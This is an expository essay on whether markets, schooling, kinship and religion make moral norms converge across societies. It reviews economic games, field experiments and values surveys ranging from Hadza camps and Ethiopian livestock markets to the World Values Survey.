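Researchers often describe a refusal in the ultimatum game as the enforcement of a fairness norm. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, argue that spite is the driving motive. In their model, a player cares about money, dislikes having less than the other player, and asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They call the second motive spite and the third morality. A simplified version shows how the two interact. If a responder gives weight s to spite and weight m to morality, and would offer at least as much as she demands, the lowest share of $100 she accepts is

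100s/(1 − m + 2s).

Morality alone can't make her refuse an offer, but it strengthens the effect of spite. If she has no spite (s is 0), she accepts any offer, however moral she is, because refusing destroys money and a world in which everyone refused would be no richer. If s is 0.2 and m is 0, she refuses anything under about $14. If m rises to 0.5, her minimum rises to about $22, because she gives less weight to the money she would lose by refusing.

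The result depends heavily on how Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe define their terms. Their model treats spite as equivalent to disliking a split that gives you less than the other player. Many people would call that a sense of fairness, at least when the other player did nothing to earn the larger share. The model also leaves out other moral motives, such as the belief that greedy people deserve to lose something. The paper is better evidence that refusals have more than one source. Using another team's data, they identify two types of people who refuse low offers: some give nothing in the dictator game, while others give a large share. A high rate of refusal in a society might therefore come from people defending a norm of sharing, or from people who would not share themselves.

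Barr and colleagues asked whether a single motive, a dislike of inequality, could explain how whole societies play. In their model, a player's satisfaction in a two-person game is

own share − (a/4) × (difference between the two shares)²,

where the whole sum counts as 1 and a is the strength of the dislike. A dictator who gives x keeps 1 − x, so the difference is 1 − 2x. Satisfaction is greatest when

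x = 1/2 − 1/(2a),

or when x is 0, if a is less than 1. With an a of 2 the dictator gives 25 per cent, and with an a of 5 the dictator gives 40 per cent. If we take the average gifts at face value, a is about 2 among the Hadza, who gave 26 per cent, and about 17 in rural Missouri, where people gave 47.

The model correctly predicts that societies with higher dictator gifts will make higher ultimatum offers and more often refuse offers far above half. It also correctly predicts that people who would give very little as dictators will offer more when the other player can refuse. Those who had given 0 or 10 per cent as dictators raised their offers by 23 points on average in the ultimatum game, while everyone else offered about the same.

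The inequality-aversion model predicts minimum acceptable offers poorly. People who dislike inequality should both give more and demand more, but Barr and colleagues found no apparent relation between a society's dictator gifts and its minimum acceptable offers. The Samburu gave 40 per cent on average, which implies a minimum of about 27, but their actual average minimum was 6. The Gusii gave 33 per cent, which implies a minimum of about 22, but they demanded 38. Barr and colleagues suggest that most of the societies disapprove of vengeance and that the Gusii approve of it, though they had independent evidence of these attitudes only for Yasawa. Willingness to share and willingness to punish seem to vary separately, so societies could converge on one and not the other.

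Some refusals had little to do with fairness or equality. Four Sursurunga responders in Papua New Guinea said they would refuse anything less than the full sum, and explained afterwards that they wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbours knew them as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery. Among the Maragoli of Kenya, the sessions ran so long that some players were angry when they reached the ultimatum game, which may be why several cut their offers and ended up with nothing.

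Stated ideals are another possible guide to norms. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, asked more than 600 people at eight sites, from Hadza camps to a city in Siberia, to list what makes a person good or bad. The answers had much in common, with generosity, helpfulness and honesty ranking highest overall among the virtues, and theft, dishonesty and violence among the vices. But on Yasawa the leading virtue was going to church, and in Mauritius it was speaking politely.

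The same people then played a game in which they put 30 coins into two cups, one for themselves or their own community and one for a stranger far away who shared their religion. A die was supposed to decide where each coin went, but nobody could see whether they followed the roll. People who had listed honesty among the virtues, or dishonesty among the vices, were hardly any fairer to the stranger. Each mention raised the odds of a coin going to the stranger by about 3 per cent, or roughly a fifth of a coin over the whole game, and the true effect could easily be zero. Belief in a god who knows what people do had a larger effect.

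Purzycki and colleagues could not tell whether living among people who value honesty makes a difference, because they had only eight communities to compare. Their results still give reason for caution about both kinds of evidence, because people in very different societies can name similar virtues without behaving alike, and how they play a game may reveal little about which virtues they would name.

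### Strangers, kin and the market reading

Henrich thinks people who make low offers are favouring their families, not showing weak morals, which raises a problem for using the games to test moral norms. Suppose a mother gives $40 of a $100 windfall to an unidentified player. She might think of this as ordinary decency in a city, but in a village where her sister's children are short of food, her relatives might think it irresponsible. Gurven and Winking likewise suspect that the games measure an etiquette for strangers that only market societies need. If so, the games may suit people from market societies better, as an English vocabulary test suits people who grew up speaking English.

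The ethnographic evidence for this reading is mixed. The Hadza fit it well, since they share meat widely but made low offers. The Aché also share widely, but they made high offers. The Tsimane made low offers and share little outside the family. Gifts make up only about a tenth of what a household consumes, and only about half of 570 adults said relatives or neighbours had helped them through a misfortune such as illness or a lost crop. Their low offers may therefore reflect fairly accurately how they treat people outside the family.

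The script also told each player that the other came from their own village, workplace or town, so the other player was not a stranger in the usual sense. In a Hadza camp, it could easily be a cousin. But the game removes the relationship, because the giver can't choose someone in need and the receiver can't thank the giver or return the favour. Someone who has duties only to particular people may see no duty here.

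A direct test would tell players who the recipient is. If people in small societies have stronger duties to kin, they should give more than people in market societies when the recipient is a known cousin. Even this test might be hard to interpret. In one game, Tsimane women decided how many beads to take anonymously from each of the other women in their village. They took more from friends and close relatives than from women they called enemies, perhaps because they felt entitled to a sister's beads or feared an enemy's suspicions.

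Given these objections, the cross-cultural results don't support the broadest reading, that markets make people more moral or more generous. The games leave out most of what people owe one another, and they predict everyday kindness poorly. We also can't assume that people who give in the dictator game would do the same unobserved, which weakens the case that people in market societies have internalised a norm of fairness.

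The results better support a narrower claim, that people in market societies tend to choose something closer to an equal split when they divide a windfall with someone they can't identify and a researcher is present. This pattern appeared in two rounds of experiments, the second of which found it in three different games. None of the objections explains it away. Henrich's team thinks players apply a local rule for dealing with outsiders, and the evidence on framing supports that view.

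This also affects how to interpret a narrowing of offers. Gurven and Winking think that offers vary more in small-scale societies partly because the games are so unfamiliar there. Offers might then converge as markets spread because people learn a rule for a situation where they had none, without giving up any earlier moral view. If unfamiliarity alone explained the variation, individuals should also differ less within market societies than within small-scale ones. They did in rural Missouri, where gifts typically differed from the average by 10 points, compared with 25 among the Hadza. But gifts differed by 24 points among the Emory students and only 15 among the Tsimane, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason people disagree about what to give.

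## Natural experiments and laboratory markets

Players' offers rise with market integration, but markets may not be the cause. Henrich concedes that the correlation could arise because markets attract prosocial people. Something else could also produce both fairness and trade, such as a new court, which makes it safer to do business and gives people a reason to be honest with strangers. Henrich's team did not control for courts or police.

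Suppose people offer 45 per cent in a village with a market and 35 per cent in a village without one. If the market made people fairer, offers should eventually fall after it closes, whereas they should stay at 45 per cent if fair people attracted the market. Researchers can't close markets for a generation to test this, so most have looked for places where trade arrived for reasons unrelated to how local people treated one another.

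### Folklore and old trade routes

Benjamin Enke, an economist at Harvard, studied the stories of 943 pre-industrial peoples in *Market exposure and human morality* (2023). The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which peoples told them. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue then searched the summaries by computer. They counted a concept such as "money" as present if a summary contained the word itself or any of 50 closely related terms.

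Enke picked 30 concepts related to trade and money, and scored each people by the fraction that appeared in its folklore. He measured four moral themes in a similar way: prosocial behaviour (mentions of sharing and helping, minus mentions of selfishness), trust, moral emotions such as guilt, and moral universalism. For universalism, he compared how often concepts like justice and tolerance appeared with how often concepts like family, homeland and obedience did.

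All four themes were more common in the folklore of peoples who traded more. The table shows how many standard deviations each theme rises when the market score rises by one, among peoples on the same continent with the same number of recorded motifs.

| Theme in folklore | Simple estimate | Estimate using geography |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Trust | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Universalism | 0.40 | 1.32 |
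| Guilt, shame and anger | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The simple relationship also held between peoples who lived less than 100 kilometres apart and probably shared a climate and much of their history. But the partial correlation between trade and universalism is only 0.22, so trade accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in universalism that remains after these controls. Peoples with equally commercial folklore could have very different moral themes.

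Enke used two features of geography to get closer to causation. Some peoples lived near ancient trade routes, and some lived where different kinds of vegetation meet, which gave neighbours different goods to exchange. The last column of the table uses only the differences in trade that these features predict. Suppose that living near a route raises the market score by 0.3 standard deviations and universalism by 0.12. If routes affect morality only through trade, then one standard deviation more trade raises universalism by 0.12/0.3, or 0.4. But if half of the 0.12 came from missionaries who travelled the same routes, the true effect of trade would be 0.2, half the estimate.

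This is a real worry, because trade routes did carry religions, and Enke's measure of the routes comes from a study of how trade spread Islam. The geographic estimate for universalism is also more than three times the simple one. Random error in the market score probably doesn't fully explain that gap. A score drawn from folktales surely contains a lot of error, which would make the simple estimates too small, but it should shrink all four in roughly the same proportion, and the other three grow much less when Enke uses geography. Perhaps geography influenced universalism in some way other than through trade. Enke found similar results with either geographic feature alone, which is reassuring, but both could share a flaw if living near a route and living on an ecological border each brought contact with outsiders even without trade.

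Family structure is another possible common cause. Enke, writing for the IMF (2025), notes that societies with looser kinship networks tend to develop more universalist values. People with fewer obligations to cousins may also find it easier to trade with strangers. The word counts also don't capture context, so a tale that mocks a generous fool scores the same as one that praises generosity. Enke calls his causal evidence tentative, which seems right.

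His results on education are a problem for the capability version. Peoples whose folklore more often mentioned schools and teachers scored lower on universalism, though higher on prosocial behaviour. Mentions of teachers are a very indirect sign of how well people reasoned, so this is weak evidence. Mentions of legal and political institutions also went with less universalism. If that is right, the parts of institutional complexity don't all move moral norms in the same direction, and a society with large markets and a weak state might end up with different norms from one with large markets and a strong state.

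### Neighbours in Greenland

In small Greenlandic villages, people who earn their living in the market economy live beside people who still depend on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, tested the honesty of 543 people in 13 of these villages. They compared people within the same village to hold its size, remoteness and local government constant.

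A Danish blog post, Punditokraterne's *Apropos Grønland…* (2022), quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of the task. A player rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher reports pay more. In some versions, a lower report benefits someone else, either a member of the player's own group or an outsider. The experimenters can't tell whether any one player lied, but honest reports of a fair die average about 3.5. If a hundred players report an average of 4.2, some of them have almost certainly lied.

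Market participants were more honest towards anonymous others, and they treated fellow villagers and outsiders alike. People outside the market economy were more honest towards fellow villagers than towards outsiders. Agneman (2020) reported in an earlier account of the experiments, *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*, that players cheated outsiders but consistently refrained from cheating their own group, and that people in the traditional economy accounted for the whole difference. These villagers evidently had a norm of honesty that covered fewer people.

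In the first round of Henrich's project, by contrast, villagers who worked for wages mostly offered no more than their neighbours. The results may differ because the tasks did. Keeping most of a windfall breaks no obvious rule, but a false report is a lie, and people who handle other people's money at work may have learned not to lie. Ways of living may also differ more within Greenland than they did among those villagers.

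However, nobody assigned these villagers to their jobs. A shop owner would rather hire an honest assistant, and a person who dislikes dealing with outsiders may prefer to hunt. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found that childhood background, kinship and exposure to religious and political institutions did not explain the difference, which makes such selection less likely but does not rule it out.

### Livestock markets in Ethiopia

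The Arsi Oromo of southern Ethiopia had no towns or trading centres until the emperor Menelik conquered them in the late nineteenth century. He built military camps on easily defended ground far from established trade routes. The soldiers and their families needed supplies, so people began to trade there, and after Menelik's death in 1913 the camps became ordinary market towns. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, used the accidental placement of these towns to estimate how markets affect cooperation.

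Rustagi compared people who belonged to the same clan and used the same market but lived at different distances from it. The walk takes one to five hours, and nobody has built a road to shorten it. Families rarely move closer, partly because they believe their ancestors' spirits protect them where they are. People near the markets had no more schooling than people far away, so the comparison comes close to varying access to markets while holding education fixed.

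In the main experiment, 720 people played a two-person version of the common-pot game. Each player received 6 birr, a little under a day's wage. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.75 birr for each birr they put in. Each player finished with 6 birr if both kept everything and 9 if both gave everything. Players stated how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the other player. Someone who gave more whenever the other gave more scored 1, and someone who never gave anything scored 0. The average score was 0.5.

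The score fell by 0.18, about a third of a standard deviation, for every extra 1.1 hours of walking to the market. People farther from the market also spent less time guarding their community's forest from outsiders (6 fewer hours a month, compared with an average of 28), and their communities closed the forest to grazing for less of the year.

Rustagi thinks the reason is what the markets sell. A seller knows whether a cow is sick, but a buyer may not find out for months. People who live far from a market mostly sell animals to acquaintances, and a seller who cheats them loses customers and invitations to weddings and funerals. In a market crowd of several thousand, a cheated buyer is unlikely to find the seller again. Trade there depends on trust and on an unusual punishment, a boycott of the seller's clan. Arsi ask each other's clan when they meet, so a cheated buyer can tell everyone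 which clan to stop buying from.

To test this explanation, Rustagi looked at three nearby markets that mainly sell goods buyers can inspect, like metal pots and rubber boots. People who lived close to one of these markets were more prosperous but not more cooperative. The livestock markets also open on a second day each week to sell other goods. Communities that often visited on the livestock day were more cooperative, while visits on the second day made no clear difference to how people played. However, visits on the second day did predict whether a community had grazing rules, which doesn't fit the explanation.

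This is probably the best evidence that markets can cause people to cooperate more with someone they can't identify. It comes from only three livestock markets in one region, and the sites of the markets for pots and boots were not accidents of war. The interviews about why people behave honestly are less convincing than the game, because Rustagi asked villagers directly whether market exchange taught them not to cheat. But the comparison between kinds of market matters for convergence, because if only trade that tempts sellers to cheat strengthens cooperation, two societies that buy the same share of their food could develop quite different norms.

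The effect was about as large among young adults as among old ones, who had visited markets for decades longer. This fits better with markets changing a whole community's norms, which children then learn, than with each trader learning fairness by trading.

### Railways and motorcycle taxis

In *Doux Commerce*, Posch and Raz studied the United States between 1850 and 1920, when railways and population growth joined local economies into one national market. They measured how well each county could reach buyers and sellers elsewhere, and inferred people's attitudes from censuses, newspapers, election returns and tax records.

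A county that gets a railway station may also get newcomers, newspapers and a sheriff, which makes the effect of market access hard to isolate. In an earlier draft, *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024), Posch and Raz therefore used changes in market access that did not come from local railway construction. Suppose two counties in Iowa have the same railways, but a new line in another state connects one of them to a distant city. That county can now sell to more people, although its own railways have not changed.

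Better market access led to more universalism, tolerance and trust in people generally, and shifted cooperation away from relatives. Posch and Raz doubt that changes in population diversity, wealth, information or the law explain these effects. They also followed migrants, who adapted rapidly after moving to counties with better access, especially if exposed to commerce. Other inherited values evidently last longer, since they still show up in migrants' grandchildren. Old public records are much less direct evidence of universalism than watching people divide money, but they cover ordinary behaviour that no experimenter was observing.

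*How Market Access Shapes Wellbeing and Values* (Sievert, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 4,200 people in 300 villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive a free motorcycle ride to the province's largest market one day a week for six months. Random assignment avoids the problem of selection, because prior honesty can't explain any difference between the groups.

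Nine months after the rides ended, household income was 16 per cent higher, but average life satisfaction was lower, perhaps because some villagers had gained more than others. People also believed more strongly in hard work, education and saving, and considered religious faith less important. The study's abstract mentions the old claim that markets make people more prosocial, but gives no result for it.

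The finding on religion complicates Henrich's account, in which markets and world religions both support fairness to strangers. If market access weakens faith, one supposed cause of fairness may erode the other. According to the programme for the American Economic Association's *Politics, Culture, and Values* (2026), the researchers gave other villagers a weekly ride to the city and an invitation to a church group, to separate the effect of market access from the effect of visiting the city. That comparison is less helpful for religion than for income, because the church visits might have strengthened people's faith.

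### A mouse's life for sale

The best-known evidence that markets damage morals comes from an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013. Participants in Germany could earn money by letting a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. When people decided alone, about 46 per cent were willing to let a mouse die for €10. Others bargained as buyers and sellers over how to split €20, and if they made a deal, the mouse died. In a market with many traders, about 76 per cent of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less.

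A market could have this effect because two people share the responsibility for a deal, because each trader sees that others are willing to make one, or because a seller may reason that the buyer will go to someone else. But Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir noticed that traders also had many rounds in which to make a deal, whereas people who decided alone did so once. In their own experiments, as Rustagi summarises them, repeated play caused the decline, not the market.

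Repeated rounds can lead more sellers to give in even if nobody's values change. A seller with a 10 per cent chance of giving in on any one round has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This weakens the claim that bargaining itself corrupts people, but traders in real markets face the same temptation every day, so they may still be likely to give in eventually.

Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) ran a large experiment with a varied sample of Germans, in which each trade caused real harm outside the market. Most participants refused to trade. A significant share of buyers and sellers based their decision on what others did, so the same people could end up with very different markets. Suppose that 30 per cent of people will trade regardless, 30 per cent never will, and 40 per cent will trade only if most others do. Trading then stays at 30 per cent if few people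 trade at first, and at 70 per cent if most do.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

Later experiments on markets and morals gave conflicting results, which might reflect differences between the designs. Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore ran many designs at once in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to propose online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted a design. Of these, 50 were picked at random, and 45 delivered a working experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 in each, half with competition and half without.

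The designs addressed the same question but had little else in common. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each. In the competitive version, they also earned a £0.70 bonus for reporting more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, the person who did the most work in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity. Just over half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured gifts to charity or to other players.

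On average, competition made people behave slightly worse (−0.086 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The effect of competition varied across designs far more than chance would explain. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 per cent of reasonable designs. Of the 45 designs tested, seven showed at least suggestive evidence of harm, two showed at least suggestive evidence of benefit, and 36 showed no clear effect. A researcher who ran only one of these designs could have got almost any result between −0.48 and +0.31.

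Huber and colleagues could explain only about 6 per cent of this variation using the type of moral behaviour, whether winners earned money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. There was suggestive evidence of harm in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality, but not in the higher-rated half. In a few designs, people dropped out of one condition more than the other, and excluding these designs shrinks the average effect to −0.066.

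These results make it hard to generalize from one experiment with mice. The same problem could affect the Greenland field study, which used a single kind of task where Rustagi used seven measures of cooperation. Another task might have given a different answer.

### Which norms markets support

The laboratory and field results conflict less than they seem, partly because they compare different things. Nearly all the participants in the laboratory experiments had spent their lives in market societies. A half-hour contest can show how they respond to a new incentive, but not how they would have turned out if they had grown up without markets. In Ethiopia, people near the markets belong to communities that have traded with strangers for about a century. Many of the 45 designs also had no trade in them, and a contest that rewards people for beating others differs from a market, where a seller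 needs a willing buyer.

Length of exposure probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Rustagi cites a 2025 study by Saumitra Jha, Moses Shayo and Chagai Weiss, which found that trading financial assets quickly increased people's trust.

Who is harmed by bad behaviour may matter more. An Ethiopian herder who sells a sick cow risks getting his whole clan boycotted, but a trader who lets a mouse die faces no such penalty, because the buyer has agreed to it. Enke describes an emerging consensus that morality partly evolved to support cooperation in economic production. If so, markets should strengthen the norms that protect people whose cooperation traders need, and do little to protect anyone else. In the slave trade, an extreme case, merchants could deal honestly with one another while treating the people they sold as goods. Rustagi cites evidence that slavery eroded trust in Africa.

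A proper test would need to study both long-term exposure to markets and harm to third parties. The study of forest patrols in Ethiopia comes closest, since people near the markets did more unpaid work that benefited others. But the people who benefited were neighbours who shared the forest, and the patrols were meant to keep outsiders from using it.

The evidence best supports an effect of markets on a few norms: being honest with outsiders, returning an anonymous person's cooperation, and favouring relatives less. There is little evidence that markets make people protect those whom a trade harms. Even the favourable results are mostly about averages, and these studies did not test whether societies with more trade differ less from one another. In Greenland, the gap that narrows is between how a person treats neighbours and how the same person treats outsiders.

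Trading societies can also enforce honesty in ways that others would consider unjust. Near the Arsi markets, an honest herder can lose customers because a clansman he has never met sold a sick cow. Where buyers can sue the seller, most people would think it wrong to punish the herder for that.

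## Comparisons among large societies

Greece, Japan and the United States all have national markets, courts, schools and large cities. If institutions like these make norms more alike, norms should differ less among such countries than among small-scale societies, and the differences should shrink over time. Experiments with students in different cities help test the first prediction, and surveys that repeat the same questions for decades help test the second.

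### Bargaining in four cities, punishment in sixteen

Much of the evidence that students everywhere bargain alike comes from *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991), by Alvin Roth and colleagues. Students in each city played ten rounds of the ultimatum game, each with a different anonymous partner. Others played a market game in which up to nine buyers bid for an object worth about $10 to each, and a seller could accept or refuse the highest bid.

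Behaviour in the market game converged almost completely. Within ten rounds, the winning bid in every city had risen to nearly the full $10, so the seller took almost everything. A buyer who thinks $6 is a fair price can't hold out for it, because someone else will bid $7. The students therefore reached nearly the same price without having to share any idea of fairness.

Bargaining between two people left more room for ideas about what is reasonable, and some differences between the cities remained. In the last round, students in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana still most often offered half, while the most common offers were 40 per cent in Jerusalem and 40 to 45 per cent in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo were offered less but refused no more often than the others. Roth and colleagues concluded that the cities differed in what people thought was a reasonable offer, not in how tough they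 were. The 10-point gap between cities is small compared with the gap of more than 30 points between the Quichua and the whalers of Lamalera.

In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found much larger differences with another game. In 16 cities, students in groups of four played a common-pot game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a player who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything earned 44 (20 + 0.4 × 60). In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to deduct three from any of them.

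Players in some cities punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous contributors just as much, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. Andrews, in *Who punishes?*, defines it as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

This greatly affected how well groups cooperated. Students in Boston contributed about 9 tokens on average without punishment and 18 with it, while students in Muscat, the capital of Oman, contributed about 10 either way. The forum post *Anti-social Punishment* lists six other cities where the chance to punish had little effect: Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens. Across all 16 cities, average contributions ranged from about 5 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from about 6 to 18 with it, so giving everyone the same means of punishment nearly doubled the gap between the highest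 and lowest cities.

Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. A free rider who loses tokens may suspect the most generous members of the group and punish them in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, meaning that people more readily excuse acts such as tax evasion. With only 16 cities, it is hard to separate these influences from other differences between places such as Boston and Muscat.

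The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Roth's team mainly measured how people share, while Herrmann's measured how they enforce cooperation. Sharing and enforcement also varied separately in the small-scale societies. Roth's players changed partners every round, so they could not pursue a feud, whereas Herrmann's stayed in the same group. No city took part in both studies, and Herrmann's sample covered a wider range of governments and legal systems.

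All the players were students, so evidently years of schooling don't remove differences in how people treat a generous stranger. That counts somewhat against the capability version of the claim. The results also count against the simplest institutional version, because Athens and Boston both belong to large market societies. Trust in the courts and the tax office may matter more than the size or complexity of those institutions.

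### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) measured convergence directly, using the answers of 406,185 people from 76 national cultures, collected in seven rounds up to 2022. They selected the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country.

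For each question, the researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages to measure how widely countries differed. They also calculated how far each country's averages lay from the global median to see which countries had become unusual.

Values diverged by both measures. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The average change was small, about 0.004 per round, or 0.024 from the first round to the last on a scale of 0 to 1. But it was much larger for questions about tolerance and self-expression. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

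Jackson and Medvedev followed 33 countries that took part in the survey in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, to check whether the divergence arose only because the survey added more unusual countries over time. These 33 countries also diverged, but only between the 1990s and the 2000s. After that, the spread was roughly stable.

Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. When the survey first reached them, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Both countries became more tolerant of divorce, but Australia's score rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's only from 0.10 to 0.15. The gap between them therefore grew from 0.35 to 0.59, which the direction of change alone does not show.

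Divergence of this kind could be temporary. Suppose every country will eventually move from 0.1 to 0.9 on some question, but a few start thirty years before the rest. The spread is small at first, widens while the early countries move, and shrinks as the others catch up. Canada and Hong Kong could fit this pattern. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened, but by 2020 Hong Kong was close to where Canada had been twenty years earlier.

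Other results don't look like a delay. Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience, and the average answers of Asian and African countries to the seven most divergent questions have hardly changed in forty years. Wealth hasn't had the same effect everywhere either. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over much the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong but fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

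Countries with similar incomes have nevertheless held similar values throughout the period, and income has been the strongest predictor of this similarity. But the standardised effect of geography rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last, so neighbouring countries have grown more alike while the world as a whole has grown less alike. This may be because countries mostly copy, trade with and receive migrants from their neighbours. Earlier research also found that members of the European Union were becoming more similar.

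These answers to an interviewer may not match what people do. Surveys may also exaggerate moral disagreement by leaving out what everyone accepts, since their designers have little reason to ask whether murder is wrong. But the results still count against the idea that wealth and contact between countries are enough to make their values converge.

Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna provide the best survey evidence for convergence through learning. They found that more educated people around the world answer more like Americans. Better reasoning might be the cause, but many schools and universities also teach Western ideas and use Western books, so the result fits both versions of the claim.

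### Friends, compatriots and strangers

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical money between two recipients. In two questions, each person split $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and someone closer to them who was equally well off. The closer person might be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. A last question asked them to divide money between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world.

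People's answers measure moral universalism, or how equally they treat those near to them and those far away. Someone who always splits the money equally is a full universalist. The answers don't measure generosity, because people could keep none of the money for themselves.

On average, people gave the more distant person about 26 per cent of the money in China, India and Israel, and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model in which people divide the money in proportion to how much they care about each recipient. Under this model, a person who gives 26 per cent to the more distant recipient cares roughly 2.8 times as much about the nearer one (74/26), and a person who gives 46 per cent cares roughly 1.2 times as much (54/46).

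People in different countries agreed far more about which relationships count most. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured relatives more than any other group. They also seem to have thought this was right. Those whom the interviewer asked to do what was morally right gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than those who were not asked.

People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist than people in poorer ones. The correlation between income and universalism was −0.24, just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. The relationship came entirely from choices among compatriots (−0.43). In choices between a compatriot and a foreigner, universalism was unrelated to income (−0.01).

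This is surprising after the earlier evidence that trade makes people fairer to strangers. Part of the explanation may be that a gift in the dictator game depends on how much a player cares about a stranger compared with himself. Markets could increase that without changing how much he cares about strangers compared with his friends. National income is also a poor measure of how much people trade, since many people in poor countries sell at a market every week. But Enke's folklore study and the research on American counties found more universalism where there was more trade. Either those effects are too small to show up between countries today, or something else outweighs them.

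The results on education are a problem for Singer's view that reasoning widens the circle of moral concern. In rich Western countries, people with a college degree were more universalist than their compatriots. In poor and middle-income countries they were less universalist, and in rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, there was no clear difference. The pattern was similar for people living in big cities. If better reasoning led people towards universalism, it should do so in Kenya as well as in Norway, though a degree is only a rough sign of reasoning ability.

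Family structure may explain more. In societies with tight kinship, people belong to clans, live with their extended families and trace descent through one side of the family. Economic life has traditionally depended on relatives, so people benefit from being loyal to them. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke, 2023) reports that such societies tend to rely on revenge and on shame before others, while societies with loose kinship rely more on guilt and on rules that apply to everyone.

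Universalism was lower in countries where kinship had historically been tight. The correlation is −0.42 after adjusting for income, but only −0.18 without the adjustment, which could be due to chance. The link with cousin marriage, a sign of tight kinship today, is more robust (−0.44 with the adjustment and −0.32 without). Some researchers trace the looser families of Western Europe to the medieval Church, which forbade cousin marriage. If they are right, two countries with equally modern markets could still differ in universalism because of medieval marriage rules.

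Democracy may also increase universalism. Cappelen and colleagues compared people of different ages within countries and found more universalism among those who had lived under democracy for a larger share of their lives. However, about 7 per cent of respondents consistently favoured the more distant person, apparently because they or the interviewer had mixed up the two recipients, so the researchers reversed those answers. Without this correction, the effect of democracy is not statistically significant, though most of the other results barely change.

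Differences between countries accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation in universalism. Two people from the same country can easily disagree more than the average Ethiopian and the average Chinese person do. In Henrich's second round, differences between sites accounted for a similar share of the variation in dictator gifts.

### Did large societies need moralising gods?

Religion is another institution that large societies might share. In Henrich's account, belief in gods who punish cheats helped societies grow. *Gods are watching and so what?* reports that, in anthropological databases, larger and more stratified societies are more likely to believe in supernatural punishment for wrongdoing, but the correlation can't show whether the belief came before the size and stratification or after.

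In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tried to determine whether moralising gods appeared before or after societies became complex. They used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to follow 30 regions over thousands of years. They concluded that these gods usually appeared afterwards, often once a society had more than about a million people. If so, belief in these gods could not have caused the societies to grow.

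Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the result depended on how the analysis treated missing data. About 60 per cent of the entries on moralising gods were unknown, and the analysis had counted them as absence of belief. This can easily create a false sequence. Suppose a people had always believed in a god who punished theft, but began to write only after forming a kingdom. Their first texts would mention the god, but the earlier centuries would be counted as lacking the belief, so it would seem to have followed the kingdom. When Beheim's team treated the unknown cases differently, the order reversed. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021.

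Peter Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues later repeated the work with new data and broader measures of supernatural punishment. They again found no sign that moralising beliefs had driven the growth of complex societies. They attributed both the beliefs and the growth in complexity mainly to warfare between groups, supported by productive farming and herding. The new analysis fixes the worst flaw in the earlier one, but the evidence for what people believed before writing is still thin. Researchers also disagree about which beliefs to count as moralising. Some older databases recorded a god as moralising only if it was also the creator of the world, which leaves out watchful ancestors and local spirits.

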